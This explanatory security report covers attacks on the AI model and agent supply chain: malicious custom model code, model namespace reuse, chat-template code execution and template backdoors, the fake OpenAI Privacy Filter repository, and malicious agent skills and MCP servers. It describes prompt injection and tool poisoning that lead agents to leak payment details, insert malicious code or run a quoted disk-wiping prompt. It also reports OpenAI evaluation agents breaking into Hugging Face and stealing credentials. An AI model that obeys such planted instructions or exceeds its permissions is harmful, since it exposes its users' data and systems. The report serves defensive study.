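As of October 2025, the platforms differed a lot in how they protected users. Hugging Face was the only one with documented automatic scanning. OpenMMLab's maintainers reviewed each contribution before accepting it. PyTorch Hub asked users to confirm that they trusted a repository, and ModelScope showed a warning after the download. OpenCSG documented neither scanning nor warnings. None of the five ran custom code in an isolated environment.

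### Flagged weaknesses and confirmed malice

A repository can contain Python files that never run when somebody loads the model, such as old training scripts. To leave these out, Siddiq and colleagues started from the files that the loader imports and traced which other code those files could reach. This cut 128,487 Python files to 67,009. They then ran four analysis tools on the code, with these results for Hugging Face:

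| Tool | What it looks for | Repositories flagged (of 36,697) | Most common warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Insecure habits in Python code | 2,824 (7.7%) | Use of `assert` |
| Semgrep | Code that matches known bad patterns | 1,691 (4.6%) | Use of the NumPy library with PyTorch |
| CodeQL | Flaws in how a program handles data | 1,894 (5.2%) | Possible timing attack on a secret |
| YARA | Text and bytes typical of malware | 2,562 (7.0%) | A file format for 3D engineering models |

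These percentages are very weak evidence about attacks. Of Bandit's warnings, 78% were about `assert`, an ordinary line of code that stops a program if an assumption is false. Another 10,097 were about "hard-coded passwords". Many of these are probably false alarms, because Bandit flags variables with "token" in their names, and in a language model's code a token is usually a piece of text. The same confusion might explain some of CodeQL's warnings about secrets, which made up 98% of its total.

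YARA is the only one of the four that looks for malware. The 3D file format accounted for 83% of its matches, and the next most common were signs that a program checks whether it is running on a virtual machine. Malware does this to avoid analysts, but some harmless software also makes this check. Siddiq and colleagues concluded that YARA had mostly found such indicators and no clear evidence of malware. They also tried ClamAV, PickleScan and two other scanners, which reported nothing in the code that could run during loading. But those scanners mainly inspect saved model files, so they could easily miss a malicious Python script.

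Some of the warnings point to real weaknesses. Semgrep found 494 uses of `eval`, a function that runs text as code, and Bandit found 3,803 places where a model's code downloads something else from Hugging Face without specifying a fixed version. These weaknesses are mistakes that an attacker might exploit, but someone who controls the repository can write code that does what they want, and that code may contain none of the mistakes these tools were built to find.

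The study found many careless programmers but no confirmed attackers, though some may exist. In autumn 2026, Pluto Security found 31 repositories whose scripts installed cryptocurrency miners through this same setting.

### Why people turn it on

Siddiq and colleagues also read 612 online discussions of the setting and its PyTorch Hub equivalent, `trust_repo`. Of these, 519 were bug reports or proposed code changes on GitHub, and the rest came from GitHub discussions, Stack Overflow and Hugging Face's forum. The researchers sorted the posts by the concerns raised but did not ask users why they had turned the setting on, so the posts are only indirect evidence of users' reasons.

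Many people were just trying to get a model to load. Some reported that the setting didn't work with some of the library's shortcuts, or that a cloud service didn't let them use it. Others couldn't work out where in their program to put it. To them, the setting probably looks like a fix for an error message rather than a security decision. The sample code on Hugging Face's model pages makes this more likely because it doesn't warn about the setting's risks.

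Some developers had mistakenly thought it only let the library read a model's metadata, or had confused it with choosing a version of the model.

Some leaderboards, which rank models by test scores, don't allow the setting because of the risk. Some developers also avoided it by copying a model's files and editing them by hand, while others asked the makers of Transformers to add the model's code to the library. Adding the code would be the better solution for popular models because it would then go through the library's review, but the library can't keep up with every new design.

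The sample leaves out anybody who turned the setting on, had no trouble and never wrote about it. That may well be most users.

### When an account name changes hands

A user who has read a model's custom code and found it harmless can still get different code later, because programs usually download models by name. On Hugging Face, a name consists of the account and the model, such as `acme/translator`. If the owner deletes the account, anyone can register `acme` and upload a new model called `translator`. Programs that request `acme/translator` will then download the new owner's files. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) describes two ways this can happen.

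In the first case, the company deletes its account and the model disappears with it. Programs that use the model stop working, so their developers have a chance to notice before an attacker takes the name.

The second version starts when the company transfers the model to another account, perhaps after a merger. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so users don't need to change their programs. The redirect still works if the company later deletes its old account, but it ends as soon as an attacker registers the old name and uploads a model under it. Users' programs then load the attacker's model instead of the real one. SC Media also notes that this version is less likely to arouse suspicion because there is no downtime.

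The Unit 42 researchers tested this on two cloud services that let customers deploy models from Hugging Face. Google's Vertex AI showed a green check mark beside models that Google had verified as deployable. Some of these models belonged to Hugging Face accounts that no longer existed. The researchers registered one of the account names, uploaded a model that opened a reverse shell and deployed it through Vertex AI. This gave them access to the container running the model, but the container had only limited access to the rest of Google's cloud.

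They did the same with a model in the catalog of Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. This gave them the permissions of the endpoint, the service that answers requests to the model. Those permissions would have given an attacker initial access to the customer's Azure environment. In both cases, the customer would have chosen the model from Google's or Microsoft's own catalog and might never have visited Hugging Face.

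A search of GitHub found thousands of open-source projects, some of them well known, that referred to models whose account names were free to register. One popular project used such a model by default. Kaggle, Google's site for data scientists, also offered several such models.

The researchers told Google in February 2025, and Google now scans its list every day for models whose owners have deleted their accounts. It marks them "verification unsuccessful", which prevents customers from deploying them. This removes most of the risk, but an attacker might register a released name before the next scan. The account would then exist again, so Google would have to check that it still belonged to the same owner. Saraf and Balassiano also reported the problem to Microsoft and Hugging Face but describe no similar fix by either. They wrote in September 2025 that the risk remained.

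These were the researchers' own demonstrations, and they removed their malicious code afterwards. They do not report any criminal use of the method.

### Commit hashes and signatures

The simplest protection is to request one exact version of the model. Each model on Hugging Face is a Git repository, and every commit has its own hash, which Transformers accepts through its `revision` setting. If an attacker takes over the model's name, their repository won't contain a commit with that hash, so the download fails. The hash covers custom Python code and templates in the repository as well as the weights.

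The developer has to set `revision` to the commit hash itself. The setting also accepts a branch name such as `main`, but the repository's owner can change the code that a branch points to, much as the Trivy attackers redirected tags.

Like a lock file, a fixed commit doesn't show that the chosen version was safe. It also doesn't cover anything the model's code downloads, which is why Bandit's 3,803 warnings about unfixed downloads matter. For important systems, Saraf and Balassiano recommend checking the whole repository and then keeping a private copy. They also advise companies to search their programs for model names, including in default values and comments.

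A commit hash ties the user to a single version, but model signing can also help them decide whether to accept the next one. The maker computes a hash of every file in the model and signs the list, either with a private key or through a service such as Sigstore. Before loading the model, the user's software computes the hashes again, compares them with the signed list, and checks that the signature belongs to the expected maker. Somebody who registers an abandoned account name doesn't get the former owner's private key.

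Signature checks work only if the software knows whose signature to expect and refuses unsigned models. Otherwise an attacker can upload an unsigned model or sign it with their own key. A signature also can't show that the maker's systems were secure, as LiteLLM found in October when its own pipeline signed the infected container images.

Signing is especially hard to apply to models that people run on their own computers. Makers usually publish the full-size weights, and volunteers compress and repackage them as GGUF, a format that puts the whole model in one file. Compression changes the weights, so the maker's signature would no longer match. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that GGUF files circulate without signatures or any record of how they were made, and that users tend to treat a high download count as a sign of safety.

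### Templates that run code on the host

A language model receives a single piece of text, but a conversation consists of separate messages from the user, the model and the operator (whoever set up the application). A chat template joins these messages and adds markers that show who is speaking. Each family of models uses different markers, so the template is distributed with the model, in a settings file or inside the GGUF file. Most templates are written in Jinja2, a small programming language with conditions and loops, and the software that serves the model runs the template on every request.

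Jinja2 templates can look up the properties of the values they work with. In Python, a chain of these lookups can reach functions that run system commands. Jinja2 therefore has a sandboxed mode that blocks the dangerous lookups, but the host is safe only if the serving software uses that mode.

SGLang, a program for serving language models, has a reranking feature that sorts search results by relevance. CERT/CC (2026), an American center that coordinates reports of software flaws, warned in April 2026 that a model file with a malicious template could run code on an SGLang server through this feature. The attacker would only have to publish the model and wait for someone to serve it with SGLang. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* rates the flaw's severity at 9.8 out of 10 and lists versions before 0.5.11 as affected.

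GCVE's *CVE-2026-5760* (2026), an entry in a vulnerability database, indicates that a working demonstration of the attack existed when the warning came out. The entry records no real attacks, but that assessment was made on the day of the announcement, so it doesn't cover any later ones.

The developers of llama-cpp-python, another program for running models, had fixed the same kind of mistake in 2024. Every program that interprets templates needs its own sandbox, so one project's fix doesn't protect the users of another.

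Software can also run unsafe code from other configuration files if it treats part of their text as a template. OpenAI's evaluation agents used this method when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attack began with a malicious dataset that got code running on one of the company's processing servers through both a loading script, much like a model's custom code, and a template hidden in the dataset's configuration. The agents then stole credentials and reached several internal systems. Hugging Face has since closed both routes.

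Hugging Face said on July 16 that it had found no evidence of tampering with any public model or dataset. However, the agents stored their tools and stolen data in public repositories on the site, according to the security company HiddenLayer.

### Templates that change what the model says

A template can also do harm inside a working sandbox, because it normally writes part of the model's input. Fogel and colleagues added fewer than ten lines to the templates of GGUF models, without changing the weights. If the user's latest message contained a certain phrase, the altered template put hidden instructions at the start of the input, ahead of the operator's own. Otherwise it behaved like the original. ATLAS has covered this kind of backdoor since its July 2026 revision.

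The researchers tested 18 models with four programs for running them. When a question contained the trigger phrase, the models' factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% on average. In another test, the template contained an instruction to include a web address chosen by the attacker, and the models followed it more than 80% of the time. Without the phrase, the researchers could not measure any difference from the original models.

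The attack works because the models follow their instructions. Fogel and colleagues found that models that followed instructions more faithfully were easier to exploit, though they did not establish a causal link.

These templates are more dangerous in agents, which can act on the hidden instructions. On AgentDojo, a standard test of attacks on agents, the template got OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to carry out the attacker's task in 69% of cases, Mistral-8B in 61% and Qwen3-8B in 19%. The test's built-in defense made no measurable difference. It marks outside content, such as a retrieved document, so that the model won't follow instructions in it, but the template adds its instructions to the part of the prompt reserved for the operator.

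On a second test, one defense cut Mistral-8B's rate from 83% to 36% but left the agent unable to complete any of its ordinary tasks.

The researchers then used a poisoned model in two real agent programs. A web-browsing agent sent out a user's payment details. A coding agent put malicious code into the software it was writing, so a template that changes only text can still lead to code running on the computers of people who install that software.

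All these models were the researchers' own. They uploaded several to Hugging Face to test its scanners, then took them down. The scanners gave no warning about one of them, a version of Microsoft's Phi-4. They look for malware and unsafe pickles, and the added lines are ordinary Jinja2. Fogel and colleagues reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, a program for running models at home, but neither had committed to a fix by the time of publication.

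A template is much easier to inspect than weights because it is text that a person can read. A company can compare the template in a downloaded file with the one the model's maker published, and the researchers released a tool that does this. But many people change templates for good reasons, such as adding safety instructions, so a difference doesn't prove an attack. A company that doesn't need such changes can replace the bundled template with the maker's without investigating the differences.

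A hub could instead scan for templates that both search the user's message for a particular phrase and then add instructions for the model. Fogel and colleagues say such a scanner would have caught their poisoned files. But an attacker who expected it could disguise the phrase, for example by encoding it.

Reviewing templates by hand may be practical, because the 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026 contained only 3,130 different templates. Reviewers could check each template once, and the site could then warn users about any file whose template wasn't on the approved list. A disguised phrase would not get around this list, because any change to an approved template makes it a new one.

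## The fake OpenAI Privacy Filter repository of May 2026

In May 2026, somebody copied the Hugging Face page of OpenAI's new Privacy Filter model and added an instruction to start a script, which installed a credential stealer on Windows machines. The fake repository briefly reached the top of the site's trending list. The method was cruder than using custom model code or chat templates, because users had to start the script themselves, whereas model code and templates run when another program, such as Transformers, loads them.

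### The real model and the copy

OpenAI Privacy Filter is a model that finds and masks personal details in text, such as names, addresses and account numbers, as well as passwords and API keys. OpenAI (2026) released it in April, with a model card (a document describing the model) dated April 22. It is small enough to run on a user's own machine, so a company can mask these details in its records before sending them anywhere.

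The real repository, `openai/privacy-filter`, contains weights in safetensors format, a signature and some settings files, but no script to launch. Developers load the model through Transformers with a few lines of Python.

The fake repository was called `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), its description was almost identical to OpenAI's and linked to the real model card. It differed only in its instructions, which told users to download the whole repository and run `start.bat` on Windows or `loader.py` on Linux and macOS. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the script would supposedly install everything the model needed and start the model.

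The repository used the model's exact name, and its account name, "Open-OSS", sounded plausible for OpenAI's open models, some of which are called gpt-oss. A person who found the page in a search or a ranking could easily mistake it for the official one. HiddenLayer calls this typosquatting, although "Open-OSS" is not a likely typo for "openai".

Using safetensors weights and turning off `trust_remote_code` are precautions against malicious pickles and custom model code, but they did not help here because the victims started a script by hand, which bypasses the model loader. The victims knew they were running code but were wrong about who had written it. The mistake is understandable, since many legitimate projects ask users to run a set-up script. They could have seen on OpenAI's own page that this model didn't need one.

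### From the script to the stealer

HiddenLayer divides the attack into six stages:

| Stage | What the attacker achieved |
|---|---|
| 1. Lure | The user downloaded the repository and started the script |
| 2. Loader | The script put on a show of normal activity, then fetched a command from a public web page |
| 3. Hidden command | PowerShell, a Windows program for running commands, ran the fetched command without opening a window |
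| 4. Downloader | The command downloaded a second script from the attacker's server and started it |
| 5. Preparation | The second script sought administrator rights, told Microsoft's antivirus program to ignore the stealer, and launched it |
| 6. Theft | The stealer collected passwords and other data and sent them out |

The loader began with decoy code that created a `DummyModel`, made up a dataset and printed what looked like training progress. The output resembled that of an ordinary machine learning program. Someone skimming the code from the top would have seen nothing odd, though a more careful reader might have wondered why a finished model needed training.

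The loader then called a function named `_verify_checksum_integrity`, which did not check anything. It turned off the test that confirms a website's identity, decoded a disguised web address, fetched a command from that address and passed it to PowerShell. A checksum works like a hash, and programs often compare checksums to confirm that a download is undamaged. The name therefore made the function look harmless, even though it contacted a website. The function also suppressed errors, so users on Linux and macOS, where the PowerShell step failed, saw no sign that anything had gone wrong.

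If the second script lacked administrator rights, it triggered the standard Windows permission prompt, which gave the user one more chance to stop. But a person who has just started an installer half expects that prompt and may well accept it.

The second script launched the stealer through a scheduled task with a name like that of Microsoft Edge's updater, then deleted the task two seconds after starting it. Unlike the program in the March LiteLLM attack, the malware did not set itself up to survive a restart. It did not need to, because it could steal the data it targeted in a single run.

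The stealer looked for saved browser passwords and cookies, Discord accounts, cryptocurrency wallets, and files used for SSH and other remote connections. It also took screenshots. Stolen session cookies can let a thief into an account that is already logged in, without the password or a second login step. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run the files on Windows to wipe the machine before logging into anything from it.

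### A command kept on a public page

The loader got its command from JSON Keeper, a free site where anyone can post text and share the link. The attacker could change what the malware did by editing that text, without modifying the repository.

This weakens several precautions. A developer who read every file in the repository would have found the code that fetched the command, but not the command itself. Pinning the download to one commit hash would have kept the loader the same, but the attacker could still have changed what it ran. Two people with identical copies could have received different malware on different days. HiddenLayer found that the second script, which came from the attacker's server, varied slightly over time.

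Copies that people had downloaded before the repository was removed could still fetch the command. Every copy depended on the same page, so deleting or blocking that page would have disarmed any copy that had not yet run. HiddenLayer published the page's address so that companies could block it and search their records for earlier connections.

### What the popularity figures measured

The repository reached first place on the trending list with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated".

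Its best evidence is the usernames of the 667 accounts that liked the repository. Of these, 504 consisted of a first name, a last name and three digits, and another 153 combined an adjective, a noun and four digits. Only 10 fitted neither pattern. This suggests that a program created the accounts in bulk. Many real people have usernames like these, but 667 unconnected visitors would not almost all choose from the same two patterns.

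HiddenLayer gives no separate evidence about the downloads, but it already found them suspicious in the first version of its warning, written while the repository was still online. The suspicion is reasonable given how Hugging Face counts downloads. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the site counts every request for certain files, usually a small settings file, even if the request is only for information about the file. Its *Publisher Analytics* states that the figures count repeated downloads by the same user separately.

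Reaching 244,000 in 18 hours takes about four requests a second. One ordinary computer could do that without downloading the model even once.

TechRadar's *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face* reported that the malware had gone out to "more than 240,000 computers", but heise online's *Infostealer on AI platform Hugging Face disguised as OpenAI repository* noted that the attackers had probably automated some of the downloads to raise the ranking. A genuine download caused harm only if the person then ran the script on a Windows machine. The number of people who did so is unknown and could be a tiny fraction of the 244,000 downloads.

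Hugging Face can estimate how many people downloaded the files better than outsiders can. It can produce logs that list each request with a disguised user ID or network address, which would help to establish whether the requests came from one computer or thousands of visitors. But no one could tell from those logs who ran the script.

A small number of victims could still lose a lot. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* cites data from the security company KELA showing that infostealers had taken at least 347 million credentials from about 3.9 million machines, an average of nearly 90 per machine.

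### From false popularity to real trust

Buying or faking a few hundred likes can lift a repository in a ranking, which shows it to people who would never have searched for it and gives them a reason to trust it. A visitor who sees a model in first place will probably assume that thousands of others have tried it without trouble. Some visitors download it and perhaps like it too, and this genuine activity may keep the repository near the top after the attacker stops buying or faking likes.

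It is not clear which of the two numbers mattered more. In the forum thread *What Factors Determine the "Trending" Sort on Hugging Face Models?*, a user asked whether the list relied on downloads, likes or something else, and another replied that the formula was probably not public. Hugging Face tells researchers that download counts are "useful but imperfect" and less reliable for fine-grained rankings, but it does not show this caution to people choosing a model from the trending list.

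Reaching first place may also have ended the attack sooner, since security researchers look at popular repositories too. HiddenLayer found the fake within about a day of its rise. By then, six less prominent repositories with almost the same loader had been online for nearly two weeks.

Fake popularity remained a problem on model hubs for the rest of the year. In a campaign that became public around the start of December, JFrog found 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces (pages that host small applications) connected to 1,559 GitHub repositories advertising cheats for games such as Roblox. CyberSec24's *Fake Game Cheats on GitHub and Hugging Face Spread Malware* (2026) reports that some of the GitHub accounts had exchanged roughly 340,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes. The attackers targeted gamers, not AI developers, but they again used a trusted site and fake popularity to lead Windows users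 to a credential stealer.

### Six earlier repositories and a possible wider campaign

An account called `anthfu` had uploaded all six related repositories on April 24, two days after the date on OpenAI's model card. Their names used well-known model families, including Qwen and DeepSeek, and one advertised a model trained on the reasoning of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. So the attacker probably chose whatever people were likely to look for that month, rather than targeting Privacy Filter in particular.

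The connection between the two accounts is strong. Their loaders were nearly identical and fetched commands from the same JSON Keeper page, so one edit to that page would have changed the malware for all seven repositories. Some of the accounts that had liked the fake OpenAI model also followed `anthfu`.

The evidence connecting the repository to a wider campaign is much weaker. On April 26, the server that later supplied the stealer was distributing a different Windows program. That program contacted a domain known from an attack that the security company Panther had described in April. In that attack, a malicious npm package called `trevlo` installed ValleyRAT, a tool for controlling computers remotely. HiddenLayer concludes that the campaigns are "possibly linked" and probably part of a broader operation against open-source software.

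The evidence is too weak to name the Chinese group Silver Fox as the author of the fake repository. The Hacker News describes the Hugging Face attack as a new way of delivering ValleyRAT, a tool it says researchers attribute exclusively to Silver Fox. But the fake Privacy Filter delivered a separate stealer, and HiddenLayer does not report finding ValleyRAT in it. Criminals also rent servers and buy services from one another, so attacks that share a server may have only a supplier in common.

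### What Hugging Face did

Hugging Face removed the repository and confirmed to HiddenLayer that it had broken the site's terms of service. TechRadar reports that the related repositories were also removed.

Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026) lists no changes to rankings or verification from May 28 to June 30, the weeks after the attack. Hugging Face may have made changes at another time, or without announcing them, since describing defenses against fake likes makes them easier to avoid. On June 8 it introduced its own form of Trusted Publishing, which protects honest publishers from token theft but does not stop a stranger from opening a new account under a misleading name.

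Hugging Face's existing "Verified" badge could have helped users spot the fake. An organization can get the badge by proving that it controls a domain name, and OpenAI's page on the site has one. According to Hugging Face's *Advanced Security*, the feature is part of the paid plans. Many honest publishers therefore have no badge, and users get used to ignoring its absence. Checking for the badge is still useful when a page appears to offer a large company's model, because the company's real account is likely to have one.

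A stricter approach would have a person review each new repository before it enters the top of the trending list. Few repositories get there, so this would take far less work than reviewing every upload. A reviewer of this one would have found OpenAI's text under another account's name, with an added instruction to run a script. Copied text alone would be a poor reason to block a repository, because volunteers who repackage a model often reuse its original description.

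### Why scanning the repository was not enough

According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, a general malware scanner, ClamAV, checks every file in a repository, not only model files, whenever someone changes the repository. Since October 2025, the site has also shown results from VirusTotal (2025), a service that collects results from many scanners. HiddenLayer does not report whether any of these scanners flagged `loader.py`, but the repository remained available long enough to top the rankings.

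The script would have been hard for a scanner that looks for known malware to detect, because it contained only a disguised address and the code to run whatever was there. The stealer itself was on a different server, two downloads away. Editing the JSON Keeper page would not have triggered a new scan, because it did not change the repository.

An ordinary Python script stored beside the weights may fall outside the scope of scanners built for AI models, which look mainly for other things. Hugging Face added several of these scanners because of formats such as pickle. ThreatRoundup reports that in the November 2026 campaign run by an AI agent, the attacker's second fake model contained only code and no weights, and that Hugging Face showed no warning.

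Running the files in isolation might not have exposed the attack either. A system that loads each model and monitors the result would never start `loader.py`, because loading a model does not involve it. If the system did start the script on Linux, it would record fake training and a request to a public website, and then the PowerShell step would fail. On Windows, the stealer checked for signs of a virtual machine or an analyst's tools.

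The loader's code was the better clue. A function that was supposed to check a file fetched text from the internet and passed it straight to a program that runs commands. A scanner that traces how data moves through a script, as Zhao and colleagues' scanner did for pickles, could flag this without knowing what the text would be. It would raise some false alarms, because some legitimate installers also download and run code. But few of them also turn off the check on the website's identity, hide the window and suppress every error, as the loader did.

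## Malicious skills and tools for AI agents

The people who downloaded the fake Privacy Filter had to start its script themselves, but a user of an AI agent may approve only the installation of a skill or tool. The agent then decides when to use it and which commands to run. Since 2025, attackers have published malicious add-ons for agents, including hundreds on ClawHub, a registry of skills for the OpenClaw agent.

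### What skills and MCP servers contain

An agent skill is a folder built around a file called `SKILL.md`, which describes a task and gives instructions for doing it. The skill's author can add scripts and reference documents. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA) explains that an agent first sees only the skill's description. If the skill seems useful for the current task, the agent loads the full instructions, which can direct it to read files, run commands or send messages.

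Most skills are only text. Of the 67,453 skills that Koc and colleagues collected from ClawHub on May 31, 2026, 10% included code files. But a skill without code files can still get an agent to run code. Xiong and Zhang (*After the Party*, 2026) searched ClawHub skills for wording that suggests particular abilities and found signs of running system commands in 58% of them.

An MCP server gives the agent a list of tools, each with a written description, and runs a tool's code when the agent calls it.

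An attacker can put ordinary malicious code in a skill's script or in an MCP server, where it runs with the permissions of the person using the agent. An attacker can also do harm with text alone, because a model may treat a skill's instructions or a tool's description much like a request from its user. An added instruction to upload a password file may be enough to make the agent do it. Researchers call this prompt injection, or tool poisoning when the text is in a tool's description.

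### An email tool that changed

Postmark is a service that companies use to send email from their software. In 2025, an npm package called `postmark-mcp` let agents send email through Postmark. Postmark had not made the package and had never published its MCP server on npm. According to the security company Koi, a developer had copied the code from Postmark's public repository and published it under the same name.

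The first 15 versions of the Postmark-MCP package worked as expected. Version 1.0.16, which ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates to September 17, 2025, had an extra line of code that added the developer's address to the BCC field of every email. The developer therefore received a hidden copy of each one, including any password resets and invoices.

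This is a rug pull, in which an author offers a harmless tool, waits until people rely on it, and then makes it malicious with an update. Anyone who inspected one of the first 15 versions of `postmark-mcp` before installing it would have found nothing wrong. Postmark says the developer used the early versions to build trust. Koi found that the developer used a real name and had other legitimate projects, and it leaves open whether the developer decided to make the tool malicious only after releasing the early versions.

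The agent could not notice the change either. It gave the tool a recipient and a message, and the tool added the extra address and reported success. Even a user who approved each email would have seen only the agent's request.

Koi guessed that about 300 organizations were sending the developer between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day. It started from 1,500 downloads a week and assumed that a fifth of them were in active use. But ThaiCERT puts the total at a little over 1,643 downloads, so 1,500 can't have been a typical weekly figure. That is about 100 downloads for each of the 16 versions, and many of those may have been automatic.

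The developer did not answer Koi's questions but deleted the package from npm. This prevented new installations, but existing copies kept sending out their users' email.

Some skills can change without a new release. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, a Snyk report (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii et al., 2026), describes a skill for Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The skill has the agent check Moltbook's website every few hours and download any new instructions. The site's operators could therefore have redirected the agents of 1.5 million users, though the report doesn't claim that they did.

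By August 2026, attackers had used rug pulls with skills too. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that Zenity Labs found copies of existing skills that attackers had later modified to steal credentials. One family of these copies had 1.7 million downloads, though that figure doesn't show how many users were victims.

### An instruction to wipe the computer

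Amazon Q Developer is an AI coding assistant available as an extension for the code editor VS Code. In July 2025, a hacker got a destructive prompt into an official release. The prompt, quoted in 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, described the reader as an AI agent with access to files and a command line, whose goal was to "clean a system to a near-factory state" and delete cloud resources.

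The hacker claimed to have just submitted a pull request. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) reports that the project's build configuration contained a GitHub token with too many permissions, and that the hacker used it to commit code that Amazon's release process then included automatically. Both accounts may be right if the pull request started a build that exposed the token. The Ultralytics attacker had also used a pull request to get into that project's pipeline.

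The hacker also added code to pass the prompt to Amazon Q's command-line agent. According to Vulners' *CVE-2025-8217 Inert Malicious script injected into Amazon Q Developer Visual Studio Code*, this code ran when the extension started, so the user would not have had to ask the agent for anything. The hacker needed only enough code to start an agent, because the deletion instructions were in the prompt.

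AWS says no customer was harmed because the added code contained a syntax error and could not make the call. SC Media quotes the hacker as saying the wiper was "designed to be defective" as a warning about Amazon's security. Either way, Amazon's own checks did not protect its customers. Amazon released the altered version, 1.84.0, on July 17 and did not know about the change until researchers reported it on July 23, according to mbgsec's *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands* (2025).

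Nearly a year later, Amazon fixed a flaw that could have let attackers run commands without getting into the company's repository. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) explains that Amazon Q could automatically run commands from the configuration files of any project the user opened. The user first had to agree to trust the project, but did not have to approve each command.

### Fake prerequisites on ClawHub

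OpenClaw, a free AI agent, became very popular in early 2026, and thousands of people published skills for it on ClawHub. To publish a skill, they needed only a `SKILL.md` file and an account more than a week old, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026).

Koi (2026) examined all 2,857 skills then on the registry and found 341 malicious ones. It attributed 335 of them to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. Many posed as tools for cryptocurrency traders or YouTube users, and 29 had names close to that of ClawHub's own command-line program. The attack usually went like this:

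1. The user installed a skill with professional-looking instructions.
2. Under "Prerequisites", the instructions said that the skill needed another program.
3. On a Mac, a link led to a page with a command to paste into the Terminal. On Windows, it led to a ZIP file with a password, which kept antivirus scanners from looking inside.
4. The command or program installed malware. On Macs this was Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month and which takes browser passwords, SSH keys and cryptocurrency wallets.

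Either the user or the agent could carry out the third step. In some skills that TrendAI found, the agent read the instructions and presented the fake requirement to its user, and then a pop-up window asked for the user's password. The request for the extra program therefore came from an assistant the user already trusted.

A few skills worked differently. Two tools for the betting site Polymarket hid a line among hundreds of working ones that opened a reverse shell whenever the agent searched for a market. A weather skill called `rankaj` sent the agent's settings file, where users keep their keys, to an outside website.

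Fake prerequisites also dominated later collections. *MalSkillBench* (2026) gathered 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, of which 607 (86%) used a fake prerequisite. The researchers conclude that most of these attacks were familiar supply chain tricks in a new setting. Snyk's report emphasizes text more, finding prompt injection in 91% of the malicious skills it confirmed. The two reports may differ mostly in their definitions, because Snyk counts any deceptive instruction outside a skill's stated purpose as prompt injection, which could include a fake prerequisite.

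### Why the counts differ

Snyk scanned 3,984 skills that ClawHub had hosted by February 3, two days after Koi published its results. It found critical problems in 534 (13.4%) and a flaw of some kind in 1,467 (36.8%). Beurer-Kellner and colleagues then checked flagged skills by hand and confirmed 76 malicious payloads.

Koi had called 12% of the registry malicious, while Snyk confirmed only 2%, mainly because Snyk's researchers did not have time to review everything their scan had flagged. Snyk's count of 76 is therefore a minimum. Koi's job was easier in one respect, since nearly all the malicious skills it found used the same trick. The two companies probably saw much the same malware, since Snyk's scan flagged suspicious downloads, the main sign of ClawHavoc, in 10.9% of ClawHub skills, close to Koi's 12%.

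Snyk's larger figures count skills with security problems, and even a skill with a critical problem may not be malicious. The 1,467 include skills that merely handle passwords carelessly. In the headline of the blog post announcing the study, Snyk (2026) confused security problems with malice, referring to "1467 Malicious Payloads" and to prompt injection in 36% of skills. The report itself found prompt injection in 2.6% of ClawHub skills.

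Other companies and ClawHub itself have since published more counts:

| Source of the count | Date in 2026 | Skills examined | Malicious skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | February 1 | 2,857 | 341 |
| Snyk | February 3 | 3,984 | At least 76 |
| Antiy | February 5 | Not stated | At least 1,184 |
| Koi | February 16 | Over 10,700 | 824 |
| ClawHub's automated review | May 31 | 67,453 | 206 |
| Acronis | Reported November 10 | Not stated | Over 575 |

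The number of malicious skills is a poor guide to the number of attackers, because one attacker can generate hundreds of near-identical skills with a program. Snyk counted each renamed copy separately. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* reports that the 1,184 skills counted by the security company Antiy came from twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the latest count, and Cyber Security News' *Hackers Leveraged Hugging Face and ClawHub With 575+ Malicious Skills* adds that two accounts had published 533 of the 575.

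By ClawHub's own count, the share of malicious skills had fallen to 0.3% by the end of May. This probably reflects real improvement, because ClawHub had removed or marked the skills from the first campaigns and the registry had become much larger. But a language model made almost all of those judgments, and it rated another 25,504 skills (37.8%) "suspicious", which often means only that a skill has broad powers or explains them poorly. A skill rated "malicious" may not be malware either. For example, ClawHub gave that rating to a browser tool that promoted ways around the tests websites use to block bots.

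None of these counts shows how many people lost data.

### Scanning the registries

After the reports of February 2026, ClawHub began checking skills with VirusTotal and its own review system, ClawScan, and blocking downloads of those rated malicious. Unit 42 studied the registry from February to May and found five harmful skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Two installed Mac credential stealers through the same kind of fake prerequisite as in February. A third had its malicious command at the top of a text file, followed by 22 megabytes of filler, because many scanners skip very large files.

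The other two skills made money for their authors without malware. One posed as a financial adviser for people in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Its instructions made the agent download a list of products before answering and always recommend them through links that paid the author a commission. The author could change the list at any time without altering the skill. The second skill had agents pool their users' cryptocurrency in the author's wallet, and the author bought a new token at the lowest price before distributing any. ClawHub deleted all five skills after Unit 42 reported them.

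Koc and colleagues compared three of the scanners that ClawHub uses. VirusTotal checks files for known malware, a static analysis program checks code and text for risky patterns, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector analyzes what the instructions would have an agent do. Of the skills flagged by at least one of these scanners, 82% were flagged by only one.

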